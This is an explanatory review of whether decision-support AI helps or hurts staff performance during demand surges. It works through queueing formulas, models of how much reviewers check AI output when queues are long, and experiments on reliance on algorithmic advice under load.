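# Does Decision-Support AI Help or Hurt Human Performance During Demand Surges?

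## What changes for people when demand surges, and what could AI change?

Decision-support AI is software that predicts, flags, ranks, recommends or drafts while a person keeps the decision. Hospitals use it to identify patients whose condition may be worsening, ambulance services to sort emergency calls, call centres to suggest replies, and control rooms to rank alarms. In a demand surge, work arrives faster than usual and approaches or exceeds what staff can handle. A surge can last an hour after a road accident or most of a winter. Church (2026), in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*, reported for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in England's emergency departments in October 2026 for discharge, admission or transfer. Software that saved time for staff in those departments would help them,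 but if it took up more of their time, it would do harm when they had the least to spare.

### An ordinary evening and a surge evening

A hypothetical emergency department has five clinicians on the evening shift. Each patient needs about 30 minutes of a clinician's time, so the team can treat ten patients an hour. *Using Queueing Theory to Increase the Effectiveness of Emergency Department Provider Staffing* (Green, Soares and colleagues, 2006) uses the same 30-minute assumption for a hospital in northern Manhattan. Load is the work arriving per hour divided by the work the staff can do in an hour. It is 0.7 on an ordinary evening, when seven patients arrive each hour, and 0.95 on a surge evening, when 9.5 arrive.

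On both evenings the team has enough capacity on average. Patients queue anyway, because they come in clusters and some need far more than half an hour. The standard queueing model, which Green, in *Queueing Analysis in Healthcare*, sets out for hospital planners, gives the average wait as

W = P / (capacity − arrivals),

where P is the chance that a new patient finds every clinician busy, and capacity and arrivals are both in patients per hour. On the ordinary evening P is 0.38 and the spare capacity is three patients an hour, so the average wait is about an eighth of an hour. On the surge evening P is 0.88 and the spare capacity has shrunk to half a patient an hour.

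| Arrivals per hour | Load | Chance that every clinician is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 13% | 2 minutes |
| 7 | 0.70 | 38% | 8 minutes |
| 8 | 0.80 | 55% | 17 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 76% | 46 minutes |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 88% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 9.8 | 0.98 | 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 10 or more | 1 or above | – | grows without limit |

Increasing arrivals from five an hour to seven adds six minutes to the wait, but increasing them from 9.5 to 9.8 adds three hours. Green calls the point where the wait starts to rise steeply the "elbow". The elbow comes at a lower load when arrivals or treatment times vary more, and at a higher load when the team is larger.

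These are long-run averages, calculated for a steady arrival rate, with no patients leaving before they are seen and everyone treated in order of arrival. A real department treats the sickest first, which makes everyone else wait longer. A single evening would rarely last long enough to produce the longest waits in the table. Green and colleagues also point out that congestion peaks well after arrivals do, so staff can be busiest after arrivals have already slowed.

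A small change in capacity seems to have had a large effect at the Manhattan hospital, which fits the steepness of the curve. The hospital added 12 clinician-hours a week, about 3%, and moved other hours from night to day. The share of patients who left without being seen fell from 8.3% to 6.4%, even though 6.3% more patients came. At weekends, when the hospital had cut hours, the share rose from 6.7% to 8.2%. These figures compare one hospital with itself a year earlier, so other changes may have contributed.

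### How people respond to load

The table holds treatment time at 30 minutes however full the waiting room gets. Real staff do not keep to one pace. Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in *Load Effect on Service Times*, reviewed research going back to 1954 on toll booths, banks, call centres, restaurants and hospitals, and found service times that fall with load, rise with it, or do one and then the other. Their answer to the question of what load does to service time is "It depends". To say on what, they split the time a customer spends in service into

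T = W/S + D,

where W is the amount of work the case involves, S is the speed of the worker, and D is time in which nobody is working on that case.

A rise in load can change any of these. Toll collectors facing backed-up traffic worked faster by talking less to drivers. Bank staff dropped steps such as documentation, which lowers W but doesn't change S. An emergency doctor with many patients at once loses time to interruptions and has to recall where each case stood, which raises D and W. One study in the review found that productivity fell once a doctor had more than six patients. Some staff do extra work early. For example, some triage nurses order tests when the waiting room is crowded so that results are ready when the doctor arrives. Several of the studies that looked for corner-cutting found none.

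So a shorter service time may mean that people did the same work faster or that they did less work. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tried to separate the two by studying two different jobs in one American teaching hospital. Porters who move patients between departments have few steps to skip. Across some 17,000 trips, they were about 3% faster when load rose by 20%. Among 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, stays were about 20% shorter, or more than two days, when load rose by 10%. Part of that reduction came from early discharge, which was associated with a very small increase in deaths after patients had gone home.

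The speedup did not last when load stayed high. Kc and Terwiesch measured overwork as load above the usual level over the preceding four hours for the porters and the preceding week for the surgical unit. A week at 1% above normal lengthened surgical stays by about six hours. A 10% increase in overwork was also associated with a rise of roughly 2.2 percentage points in the risk of dying in hospital, which averaged 6.8%. Load at the time had no statistically significant effect on those deaths. The data are observational and the surgical unit's load varied little, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Even so, a one-hour test of AI at high load can reproduce the speedup and miss the exhaustion.

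Extra effort also has limits. Berry Jaeker and Tucker (2017), in *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found that hospital stays lengthened as beds filled, then shortened as staff discharged patients early, then lengthened again beyond 93% occupancy. One possible explanation is that the wards had by then run out of patients who could safely leave.

Load may change what people attend to as well as how fast they work, though the evidence for this is thinner. *The Effect of Team Census on Outcomes in Trauma Patients* cites research in which children's intensive care teams shortened their discussions of the less ill patients on crowded days, but not of the sickest. That looks like a sensible way to ration time, provided the teams judged correctly who was less ill. The effect of load on test ordering is harder to predict. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department*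 offers two opposite hypotheses. A rushed doctor might order more scans as a substitute for time at the bedside, or fewer because scans take time.

### What the software asks of its user

The monitoring burden is the time and attention people spend reading, checking and dismissing what the AI produces. Much of this work is optional in the way that documentation is. Its amount and timing depend a good deal on the form the AI's help takes.

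An interrupting alert, such as a warning that a patient may have sepsis, breaks into the user's work and requires a response. Every alert takes time and attention, even if it is false. Users can override an alert by dismissing or contradicting the AI's output, rightly or wrongly. When alerts are numerous, repetitive or often false, users respond to them less, which is called alert fatigue.

A reordered worklist demands much less of the user. A radiologist still opens the next scan, but software has moved a suspected brain bleed to the top. The order may matter a great deal when forty scans are waiting instead of one. The danger also grows with the queue, because a serious case that the software wrongly puts last waits behind 39 others, and nobody has a particular reason to look there.

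When software recommends something, such as a triage category, the user has to weigh the recommendation against their own judgment. Two possible failures are automation bias, which is following wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. If the system is usually right, complacency can have no bad consequences for months.

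When AI drafts a discharge letter or a reply to a customer, staff check the text instead of writing it. This helps if reading is much quicker than writing and the errors are easy to spot. Errors that staff miss create more work later, such as correcting the letter, handling a second phone call or seeing the patient again. During a surge, the same overstretched team may have to do that work.

Managers use forecasts before a surge. If a forecast on Tuesday predicts a busy Friday evening, a manager can call in a sixth clinician, and nobody treating patients on Friday has to use the software. A bad forecast leaves the department short of staff or paying for staff it does not need.

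Any of these can change during the evening. Load-adaptive assistance adjusts its amount, timing or form to the user's workload or the length of the queue, for instance by holding back minor alerts when the waiting room is full. With adaptable assistance, the user sets the level, which gives them control but also one more thing to manage. Over months, AI use could also cause skill erosion, in which people lose unaided ability through lack of practice because AI does part of the task. Staff could lose skills during quiet periods, and the department may not notice until a busy one.

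### Two rival expectations

One might expect AI to help most when people are stretched. Suppose software saves each clinician in the invented department 1.5 minutes per patient, or 5%. On the ordinary evening, the average wait falls from just under eight minutes to between five and six. On the surge evening, it falls from 105 minutes to 45. The same saving per patient shortens the wait more on the surge evening because the department is closer to capacity. Tired people who are skipping steps might also gain more from a system that catches what they miss.

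The other expectation is that AI will give clinicians one more thing to attend to. Suppose they must spend 1.5 minutes per patient reading and dismissing the software's output. On an ordinary evening, hardly anyone would notice. On the surge evening, load would rise from 0.95 to 0.9975, and the queue would in practice lengthen all night. Clinicians could avoid this delay by reading the output less carefully, but then they might miss its errors.

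Both expectations can hold for the same system. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives versions of both from a single queueing model of AI drafts. In the model, small time savings matter most near overload, and reviewers rationally check less when the queue is long. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much attention a given system saves at peak demand, how much it requires, and how many of its errors people miss when they hurry.

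### Measuring the difference at peak

Researchers use several measures of performance, and they need not move together.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match some standard, such as the final diagnosis. Speed is the time a person spends on one case. Throughput is the number of cases the team completes per hour. As long as staff can keep up, they complete cases as fast as cases arrive, so AI can raise throughput only where work has piled up. A test in a quiet week could therefore show no gain in throughput from a system that would help greatly in a surge.

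"AI errors caught" is the share of the software's wrong outputs that the user corrects. A user who rejected everything would score perfectly, so studies also need to report the share of correct outputs that the user wrongly overrides.

Felt workload is the effort people report, and their answers depend on when researchers ask. In the Dutch study *Experienced cognitive load in the emergency department*, 14 trainee doctors rated the load of single decisions as low. But on a nine-point scale of mental effort, the median was 4 for a two-hour stretch and 5.5 for a whole shift, with higher values from 5 p.m. onwards. A rating taken after each AI suggestion might miss a burden that builds up over the evening.

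For any of these measures, the peak-load benefit is the effect of AI in busy periods minus its effect in normal periods. The overall average effect does not measure this difference, as an invented example shows. A department triages 1,000 patients without AI and a comparable 1,000 with it, and counts how many in each group it puts in the right category.

| | Patients in each group | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Effect of AI |
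|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal periods | 800 | 720 (90%) | 752 (94%) | +4 points |
| Busy periods | 200 | 160 (80%) | 154 (77%) | −3 points |
| All periods | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 906 (90.6%) | +2.6 points |

The AI made triage worse in the busy periods, and the peak-load benefit is −3 − 4 = −7 points. A manager who looks at the average in the bottom row still sees a success because four patients in five came at quieter times.

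An AI can still help in busy periods when its peak-load benefit is negative. If the AI had added one point in busy periods, for example, the peak-load benefit would have been −3. Studies therefore have to report the effect at peak alongside the difference. The choice of measure matters just as much. The software that saved 1.5 minutes per patient has a peak-load benefit of zero on speed, because it saved the same time per patient on both evenings, but nearly an hour on waiting time.

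## What do formal models predict about AI help at peak load?

The software in the invented emergency department saved or added the same 1.5 minutes of clinician time per patient every evening, but the effect of real assistance varies more. A good draft takes a few minutes to approve, while a bad one approved by mistake can take hours to correct. People also choose how closely to check the AI's output, and they may choose differently when the waiting room is full. Formal models let researchers vary these factors and calculate the consequences. The models contain very little data, so their numbers are illustrations, but they can show which quantities determine whether AI helps at peak load.

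### Why the spread of task times matters

Bartolucci and Vivo treat a team as a single server with a fixed amount of attention, C hours of it per hour. Tasks arrive at random, λ per hour on average. A task done by hand takes a varying amount of time. On an AI-assisted task the draft itself costs no human time. A person reviews it for r hours, and with probability p an error escapes the review and returns as rework. The average human time per AI-assisted task is therefore

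m = r + p × (average rework time).

In the worked example, a task takes an average of one hour by hand. With AI, review takes half an hour, but the reviewer misses an error in 15% of drafts, and the figures imply that each missed error adds about 2 hours 20 minutes. The average time with AI is therefore 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 = 0.85 hours, a saving of nine minutes per task. Tasks without a missed error take 30 minutes, while the other 15% average nearly three hours.

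The spread affects the wait because of what a new task finds when it arrives. Take a team with C = 1. The team is busy for a fraction λm of the time. If it is busy, the task in progress is more likely to be a long one, simply because long tasks are in progress for longer. Averaging over this gives a remaining time of q/2m, where q is the average of the squared task time. The expected delay from the task in progress is the product of the two, λq/2. The new task also has to wait for those already in the queue. On average there are λW of them, where W is the average wait, and each takes m hours. So

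W = λq/2 + λmW, which rearranges to W = λq / 2(1 − λm).

For a team with capacity C, the formula is

W = λq / 2C(C − λm).

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s. The denominator contains the spare capacity, as in the table for the emergency department, and the numerator contains the spread of task times. AI in the example increases spare capacity, which shortens the wait, but also increases the spread, which lengthens it.

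### The arrival rate at which AI starts to help

A standard measure of spread is the squared coefficient of variation, c², which is the variance of the task time divided by the square of its mean. It is 0.10 by hand and 1.25 with AI. Since q = m²(1 + c²), q is 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI. Writing H for work by hand and A for AI-assisted work, AI shortens the average wait if

(1 + c²_A) / (1 + c²_H) < (m_H / m_A)² × (C − λm_A) / (C − λm_H).

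The left side, 2.05 in the example, measures how much less predictable AI makes the work. The right side, which Bartolucci and Vivo call the variance budget, is how much extra unpredictability the queue can absorb. The budget grows with the average time saved and with load, since small savings matter more near capacity, as they did in the emergency department. At 0.5 arrivals an hour it is 1.59, less than the 2.05 needed, but at 0.9 it is 3.25.

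| Arrivals per hour | Average wait by hand (hours) | Average wait with AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 |
| 0.95 | 10.45 | 4.01 |
| 1.0 | grows without limit | 5.42 |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13.8 |

The two waits are equal at an arrival rate of

λ* = C(q_A − q_H) / (q_A m_H − q_H m_A),

which is about 0.76 here. Below that rate AI lengthens the wait by up to ten minutes or so, and above it the saving soon runs to hours. If 0.5 is a normal period and 0.9 a busy one, the peak-load benefit is about two hours.

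Three further calculations, not in the paper, suggest that the harm in quiet periods is less well supported than the help in busy ones. The table counts only the wait before someone starts on a task. When the time spent on the task is added, the total at 0.5 arrivals an hour is 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 with AI, and the AI route is no more than about a minute slower at any arrival rate.

The formula also treats rework as if the reviewer did it immediately after the review, in one long sitting. If it came back much later as a separate job, other tasks would not be stuck behind a three-hour block. The AI wait at 0.5 would then be 0.55 hours, the same as by hand, and the crossover would fall to about 0.52. (A task that came back would of course have to queue twice.)

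Bursts are the other complication, and an obvious one for a surge. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for clustered arrivals in which the spread of the gaps between arrivals adds to the spread of task times:

W ≈ load / (1 − load) × (c²_arrivals + c²) / 2 × m/C.

The authors' approximation implies that burstiness makes the penalty from rework less severe in this comparison, although they expect the opposite. Bursts lengthen both waits, but they lengthen the AI wait less because its average task is shorter. Raising c²_arrivals from 1 (purely random arrivals) to 2 lowers the crossover from 0.76 to 0.44, and at 3 AI gives the shorter wait at every arrival rate. The approximation is rough at low load, so the exact figures are unreliable, but there is no reason here to think that bursts put AI at a disadvantage.

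### When the queue is already growing without limit

At 1.1 arrivals an hour the team in the example cannot keep up by hand. AI can stabilise the queue if enough tasks go through it. The share has to exceed

x = (λm_H − C) / (λ(m_H − m_A)).

The share of tasks that must go through AI to keep up with demand is 32% at 1.05 arrivals an hour and 61% at 1.1. Above about 1.18, even sending every task through AI is not enough. The formula also requires the time per task with AI, including rework (m_A), to be shorter than the time without AI (m_H), so fast drafting alone is not enough.

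The measurement depends on who does the rework. If a ward or a family doctor has to correct an emergency department's mistakes, the department's own records will show a low m_A and a stable queue, even though the other team's queue has grown. Bartolucci and Vivo make this point about organisations in general, and it applies fairly strongly to hospitals, where the next team is often just as busy.

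If the queue is stable to begin with, the best choice is to send either all tasks through AI or none. Each additional task sent through AI lengthens the average wait when load is below the crossover and shortens it when load is above. This result assumes that all tasks are alike. If some were much better suited to AI than others, sending only those would make sense at any load, as the paper notes.

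A real surge ends, however. Suppose 1.3 tasks an hour arrive for four hours. Working by hand, the team falls behind by 0.3 hours of work every hour and finishes the surge with 1.2 hours of undone work. With AI, it falls behind by 0.105 hours every hour and finishes with about 25 minutes of undone work. If the escaped errors came back only after the surge, the team would keep up throughout, because the reviews alone take 0.65 hours of every hour, but it would then have about 1.8 hours of rework to do. Moving work from a busy evening to a quiet morning may help a lot if the errors can wait until morning, but a missed case of sepsis cannot.

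### Why a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long

So far the reviewer has spent half an hour on every draft however many were waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo's second result drops that assumption. Reviewers in this part of the model glance at a draft, form an estimate π of the chance that it contains an error, and decide how long to check it. An hour of checking costs θ, which stands for the delay it causes to everybody in the queue. An error that escapes costs K. Checking catches errors at a rate κ, with diminishing returns, so after r hours the remaining risk is π × e^(−κr). The reviewer picks r to make

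θr + Kπe^(−κr)

as small as possible. The first moment of checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ and costs θ. It is worth starting only if κKπ is larger than θ, that is, if the risk is above

π* = θ / κK.

The reviewer accepts drafts below this threshold without reading them. If a draft is above it, the reviewer spends (1/κ) × ln(π/π*) hours checking it, which reduces the remaining risk to π*.

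One of the paper's examples uses K = 10 and κ = 2. If reviewer time costs 1 per hour in a quiet period and 4 in a busy one, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. A draft with a 30% chance of an error gets 54 minutes of checking in the quiet period, which reduces the risk to 5%. In the busy period it gets 12 minutes, which reduces the risk to 20%. The reviewers in this example are not careless or tired, but minimising total cost makes the drafts they check four times as likely to keep an error in the busy period.

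The price θ is the extra waiting in the queue that one more hour of work per task would cause, multiplied by the cost of waiting. When θ is derived from the waiting-time formula, its denominator contains the square of the spare capacity, so θ rises even faster than the wait does. In the worked example, with review held at half an hour, θ is about 35 times higher at 0.9 arrivals an hour than at 0.5. Reviewers would respond by checking less, which changes the load and therefore θ. Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ that is consistent with the load it produces. The same workload may have more than one such value, and they do not model how a team would move between them.

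In another of their illustrations, the arrival rate stays at 0.75 and only the mix of cases becomes riskier, yet the threshold rises from 11% to 33% and the average wait from 0.75 to 1.76 hours. Many surges bring both more cases and harder ones, so both effects would apply at once.

The basic idea is older than AI drafts. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models someone who runs a series of imperfect tests while others wait. The best policy is to keep testing while the diagnosis is uncertain enough. Under some further conditions, the range of uncertainty that justifies another test shrinks as the queue grows. Sometimes the best decision is to give a diagnosis that the test results point against.

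*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026) derives nearly the same checking rule without a queue. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an existing error, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if it escapes. Checking then saves time on average only if the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. A worker who correctly estimates the AI's error rate will check until the remaining risk of an error is 0.85%, whether that risk started at 2% or 20%. A more accurate AI therefore makes the work faster but leaves just as many errors in it, until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85% and nobody needs to check. With a queue, the 0.85% threshold would rise during a surge.

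Lijo also calculates the effect of trusting the AI too much. Someone who believes it errs one-tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but actually loses 33.5 minutes once the consequences of missed errors are included. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, believing that errors are ten times rarer changes checking time exactly as much as valuing reviewer time ten times more highly. Researchers studying complacency therefore can't tell from a drop in checking alone, such as experiments have measured during busy shifts, whether people misjudged the AI or responded correctly to the queue.

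The laboratory study *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested whether people behave as a related model, without AI, predicts. Participants decided when to stop gathering information while a queue built up. They responded too little to congestion, stopping too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long, and ended up with lower accuracy and higher congestion costs than the best policy would have given. This suggests that real reviewers would cut their checking by less than the formula implies, and that some of the harm from AI in a surge could come from people who keep reading every draft carefully.

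### What hurried review does to the wait

In Bartolucci and Vivo's table, AI helps most near overload. But the table assumes half an hour of review, and people have the strongest reason to shorten that review near overload. The paper's worked example does not combine these two results. The calculation below combines them, using the paper's rework times and assumed figures for the hurried review.

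At 0.9 arrivals an hour, suppose reviewers cut their checking from 0.5 hours to 0.3 and escaped errors rise from 15% to 25%. The average human time per task goes up, from 0.85 hours to 0.88. The reviewer saves 12 minutes on each draft, but one draft in ten now causes an extra 2 hours 20 minutes of rework, which is 14 minutes per draft on average. The spread grows too, with q rising from 1.63 to 2.15. The wait becomes

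W = 0.9 × 2.15 / 2(1 − 0.9 × 0.883) ≈ 4.7 hours.

By hand it was 4.95. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain from AI has gone.

The 25% is the figure to argue about:

| Review time (hours) | Errors that escape | Average wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 11.5 |
| By hand | – | 4.95 |

If hurried reviewers missed errors in only 20% of drafts, hurrying would be the right choice and everyone would wait less. At 30%, the department would be much better off without the AI. With κ = 2, the value in Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, cutting review to 0.3 hours would let errors through in about 22% of drafts and give a wait of 3.3 hours, only slightly longer than with full review. So 25% is somewhat pessimistic. To tell whether its AI would help in a surge, an organisation would have to know to within a few percentage points how many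 errors its staff miss when they hurry, and very few will have measured that.

Checking so little may not be rational if escaped errors come back to the same team. The threshold formula holds K fixed, but in that case an hour of rework adds as much delay as an hour of review, and both add more total delay as the queue grows. Adding this to the formula caps the threshold at 1/(κ × average rework time), which is about 21% with κ = 2 and the rework times in the example. Reviewers therefore have a reason to keep checking the riskier drafts however long the queue is, unless their mistakes go to another department or to next week's shift.

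Employers can also lead workers to check AI output less at busy times. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a platform that receives 50 patients an hour. Doctors can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes and be right 90% of the time, or make their own in ten minutes and be right 95% of the time. The platform needs at least five doctors if they confirm and nine if they work independently. Its cheapest policy shifts towards quick confirmation as congestion becomes more costly, and back towards independent diagnosis as errors become more costly. The doctors in the model ignore the queue and weigh the effort of an independent diagnosis against their share of the liability for an error, which the platform sets. A manager who doesn't review the AI's output can therefore decide well before a surge that doctors will check less. Xiao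 chose the numbers so that both policies would appear in the results, so they don't show how common either policy is.

### Accurate input that creates more work

In the models above, AI does harm only through its errors. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, show that even an AI that is never wrong can add to a person's load. Their model leaves out the queue and covers a single decision by a person with limited attention. It uses rational inattention, an idea from economics. People can find out as much as they like about a case, but doing so takes effort, so they find out only as much as is worth the effort. The machine supplies accurate but incomplete information without any effort from the person, who may still have something to find out.

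Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and information costs k per unit. Someone who decides to look into a case will stop when the chance of being right reaches

A = e^(1/k) / (1 + e^(1/k)).

Time pressure and juggling several tasks raise k, which lowers A. Examining the patient is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is between 1 − A and A. Outside that range, the doctor does better to choose the more likely answer without examining the patient. For example, if 5% of patients have a disease and a hurried examination is right 90% of the time, a doctor who says "no" to everyone without an examination is right 95% of the time.

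In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI system correctly clears 800 patients and flags the other 200, including all 50 who are ill. A flagged patient therefore has a 25% chance of disease, compared with 5% before screening. The example compares a calm doctor (A = 99%), a busy one (90%) and an overwhelmed one (70%). The results follow from formulas that Boyacı and colleagues prove in their appendix.

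| | Patients examined | Missed cases | False alarms | Correct decisions | Information gathered (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, without AI | 1,000 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 99.0% | 206 |
| Calm, with AI | 200 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 146 |
| Busy, without AI | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Busy, with AI | 200 | 16 | 4 | 98.0% | 68 |
| Overwhelmed, without AI | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Overwhelmed, with AI | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |

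The last column measures mental effort. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

The calm doctor would have examined all 1,000 patients, so the AI removes 800 examinations. Each of the remaining 200 is harder, because a 25% chance of disease is more uncertain than a 5% chance, but total effort still falls by more than a quarter. The busy doctor had stopped looking for the disease and would have examined nobody. A flag makes a patient worth examining, so the AI adds 200 examinations. It also introduces false alarms, which the busy doctor avoided by never diagnosing the disease. An accurate AI can therefore make a busy doctor work harder and raise more false alarms, even though total mistakes fall from 50 to 20.

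For the overwhelmed doctor, examination is so unreliable that even a 25% chance isn't worth pursuing, so the AI changes nothing. Accurate input never lowers overall accuracy in this model, but as pressure increases, the improvement rises from 0.8 percentage points to 3, then falls to zero. The peak-load benefit, meaning the improvement at peak minus the improvement at the lowest pressure, is +2.2 points if the busy doctor counts as the peak and −0.8 if the overwhelmed one does. Both figures depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but the pattern is more general, because someone with no attention left to follow up flags gains nothing from them.

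In the main version of the model, the machine never clears anyone who is ill, so it can't cause extra missed cases. In an extension in the appendix, the person moves only part of the way towards the machine's answer, and missed cases can then rise too when the disease is common. A doctor who would have treated everybody misses no one, but may miss some ill patients when the AI suggests that certain patients are probably fine.

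### Where the models disagree

Bartolucci and Vivo predict that a reviewer with AI puts in less effort in a busy period than in a quiet one. Boyacı and colleagues predict that, under the same pressure, a person puts in more effort with AI than without it. These predictions are compatible because they involve different comparisons. In the "with AI" rows of the table, the information gathered falls from 146 bits to 68 to zero as pressure rises, which is consistent with Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction.

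The models disagree mainly about whether AI can make performance worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the AI makes mistakes, and some get through when people skip checks. In *Human and Machine*, the information is always correct, so people who skip a check only miss a chance to benefit from it. Deployed systems are more like Bartolucci and Vivo's AI, though some are nearly always correct for part of their work, such as a screening tool that very rarely clears a patient who is ill.

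The models also differ in whom extra effort affects. The busy doctor's 200 examinations take effort but delay nobody, because that model has no queue. In the invented emergency department on its surge evening, such examinations would delay everyone. If each took ten minutes, flagging one patient in five would add two minutes to the average patient's 30, enough to push load above 1. As the queue grew, each examination would hold up more patients, and the clinicians would come closer to ignoring the flags, as the overwhelmed doctor does.

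Whether that happens depends on what staff would have done without the AI. If they would have examined everyone, clearing 800 patients would save far more time than the 200 flagged ones took up. If pressure had already led them to stop examining patients, the clearances would save no time and every flag would add work.

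## In controlled experiments, does AI help most when people are busiest?

Queueing models have to be built on assumptions about how people treat AI advice as a queue builds up, but in an experiment researchers can observe it. The simplest design for measuring the peak-load benefit has four conditions, with and without the AI at low and high load.

Detecting a peak-load benefit takes many participants. The benefit is the difference between the AI's effect at high load and its effect at lower load. In a design like this, its standard error is twice that of the AI's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. An experiment can easily be large enough to show that AI helps on average but too small to show whether it helps more under pressure.

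### Recommending jokes to a queue

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, ran what is probably the most direct test. Roughly 400 people took part, according to *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan article about the study. Each played a customer service worker in an online simulation, choosing jokes for customers who arrived at random. The screen showed how the customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, and the participant had to pick, from eight others, one the customer would like.

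Participants worked for five rounds of five minutes. Their pay depended on how much the customer liked the joke and on how long the customer had been there, including time in the queue. In an example from Snyder and colleagues' instructions, a customer who got a joke after 23.5 seconds and rated it 6.5 earned the participant 16 cents. Customers still waiting at the end of a round earned the participant nothing.

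In the high-load treatment, a customer arrived every eight seconds on average, so a participant who needed longer than that per customer would fall steadily behind. Customers arrived more slowly in the low-load treatment. At each load, some participants had no algorithm, while others had an inferior or a superior one. The algorithm used the same four ratings the participant saw, along with a database of other people's ratings, to predict the customer's favourite joke. Participants saw its choice only if they clicked a button, which also selected that joke. They could still change the selection before submitting it.

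Participants with the superior algorithm recommended better jokes than those with no algorithm, while those with the inferior one did slightly worse, presumably because they followed some of its bad advice. Participants were more willing to use the advice when the algorithm was better and when load was higher.

More surprisingly, compared with having no algorithm, the superior algorithm reduced throughput time (the time it took to serve a customer) only when load was high. The inferior algorithm did not reduce it at either load. Yet participants in every treatment would have earned more by working faster.

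### Why following advice may not save time

*Algorithm Reliance* separates a worker's decision about whether to follow the advice from the decision about how long to think before following it. Thinking time matters because it affects the queue. In an invented example, a worker takes ten seconds to choose a joke unaided and three seconds to click the button and submit, and customers arrive every eight seconds. At thirteen seconds per customer, the queue grows unless the worker cuts the time spent choosing to five seconds or less.

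| How the participant uses the advice | Average time per customer | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10 seconds | 1.25 |
| Follows it for 40% of customers, after thinking for as long as before | 10 seconds | 1.25 |
| Follows it for 40% of customers, at once | 7.2 seconds | 0.90 |
| Follows it for 80% of customers, at once | 4.4 seconds | 0.55 |
| Spends two seconds looking at it, then chooses unaided | 12 seconds | 1.50 |

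The people in the second and third rows follow the advice equally often, but one has a growing queue and the other is keeping up. A study that recorded only how often people accepted the AI's output would not detect this difference. The person in the last row has taken on extra monitoring work without any benefit.

When participants in the experiment used the advice, those with high load and the superior algorithm served customers faster than the other groups did, especially in the later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to it. The other groups apparently kept deliberating. Deliberation protects quality when the advice is poor, but much of that time is wasted when the algorithm is good.

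Some of this effect may come from practice rather than pressure. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), found that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, that higher load made them rely on it more, and that the effect of load grew over time. The team's explanation is that busy workers get more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. At 7.5 arrivals a minute, nearly 190 customers arrive over the five rounds, compared with about 94 at half that rate, so the busier participants also had more chances to learn that the advice was good.

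In a real workplace, a triage nurse may have seen the software's output thousands of times before the first busy night of winter. If practice, rather than workload, makes people quick to accept good advice, an experienced team would save time on ordinary evenings too, and the peak-load benefit on speed would be smaller than the experiment implies. Under the queueing formula, the effect on waiting time could still be much larger during a surge. Comparing participants after the same number of customers, instead of the same number of minutes, would help separate the effects of practice and workload.

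Participants also got unusually good feedback, because the screen showed how much they had just earned after each customer. A nurse who sends a patient to the waiting room on the software's advice may not find out for days, or ever, whether that was right. However, participants in the 2022 paper also relied on the algorithm more after reading abstract descriptions of its benefits. Telling staff before a surge how good a system is could therefore save some of the time they would spend learning this from experience, provided the description is true of the patients who arrive in the surge.

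### Harder cases instead of more cases

Patients in a surge may be sicker as well as more numerous, and an aid that helps with quantity may not help with complexity. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested complexity alone. Thirty-two people (average age 25) acted as tenants and negotiated rental terms with a landlord played by the language model GPT-4. They had to agree on one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent included, and each issue had seven options. Each side had a private table showing how much it valued every option, and the best deals required conceding on some issues to gain on others.

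Every participant negotiated at all four levels of complexity, first without support and then with it. The support consisted of two displays. A grid highlighted options that were good for the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept, and a bar showed how close the two sides were to agreement. The software updated both displays after every offer, using only information that the tenant already had, and did not specify what the tenant should offer.

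Without support, tenants did about as well with three issues as with one. Their payoff, as a share of the maximum, fell by roughly one standard deviation from three issues to five, and by about the same amount from five to seven. With support, payoffs did not decline significantly at any step. With only 32 people, the lack of a significant decline would be weak evidence on its own, but the two patterns also differed significantly from each other.

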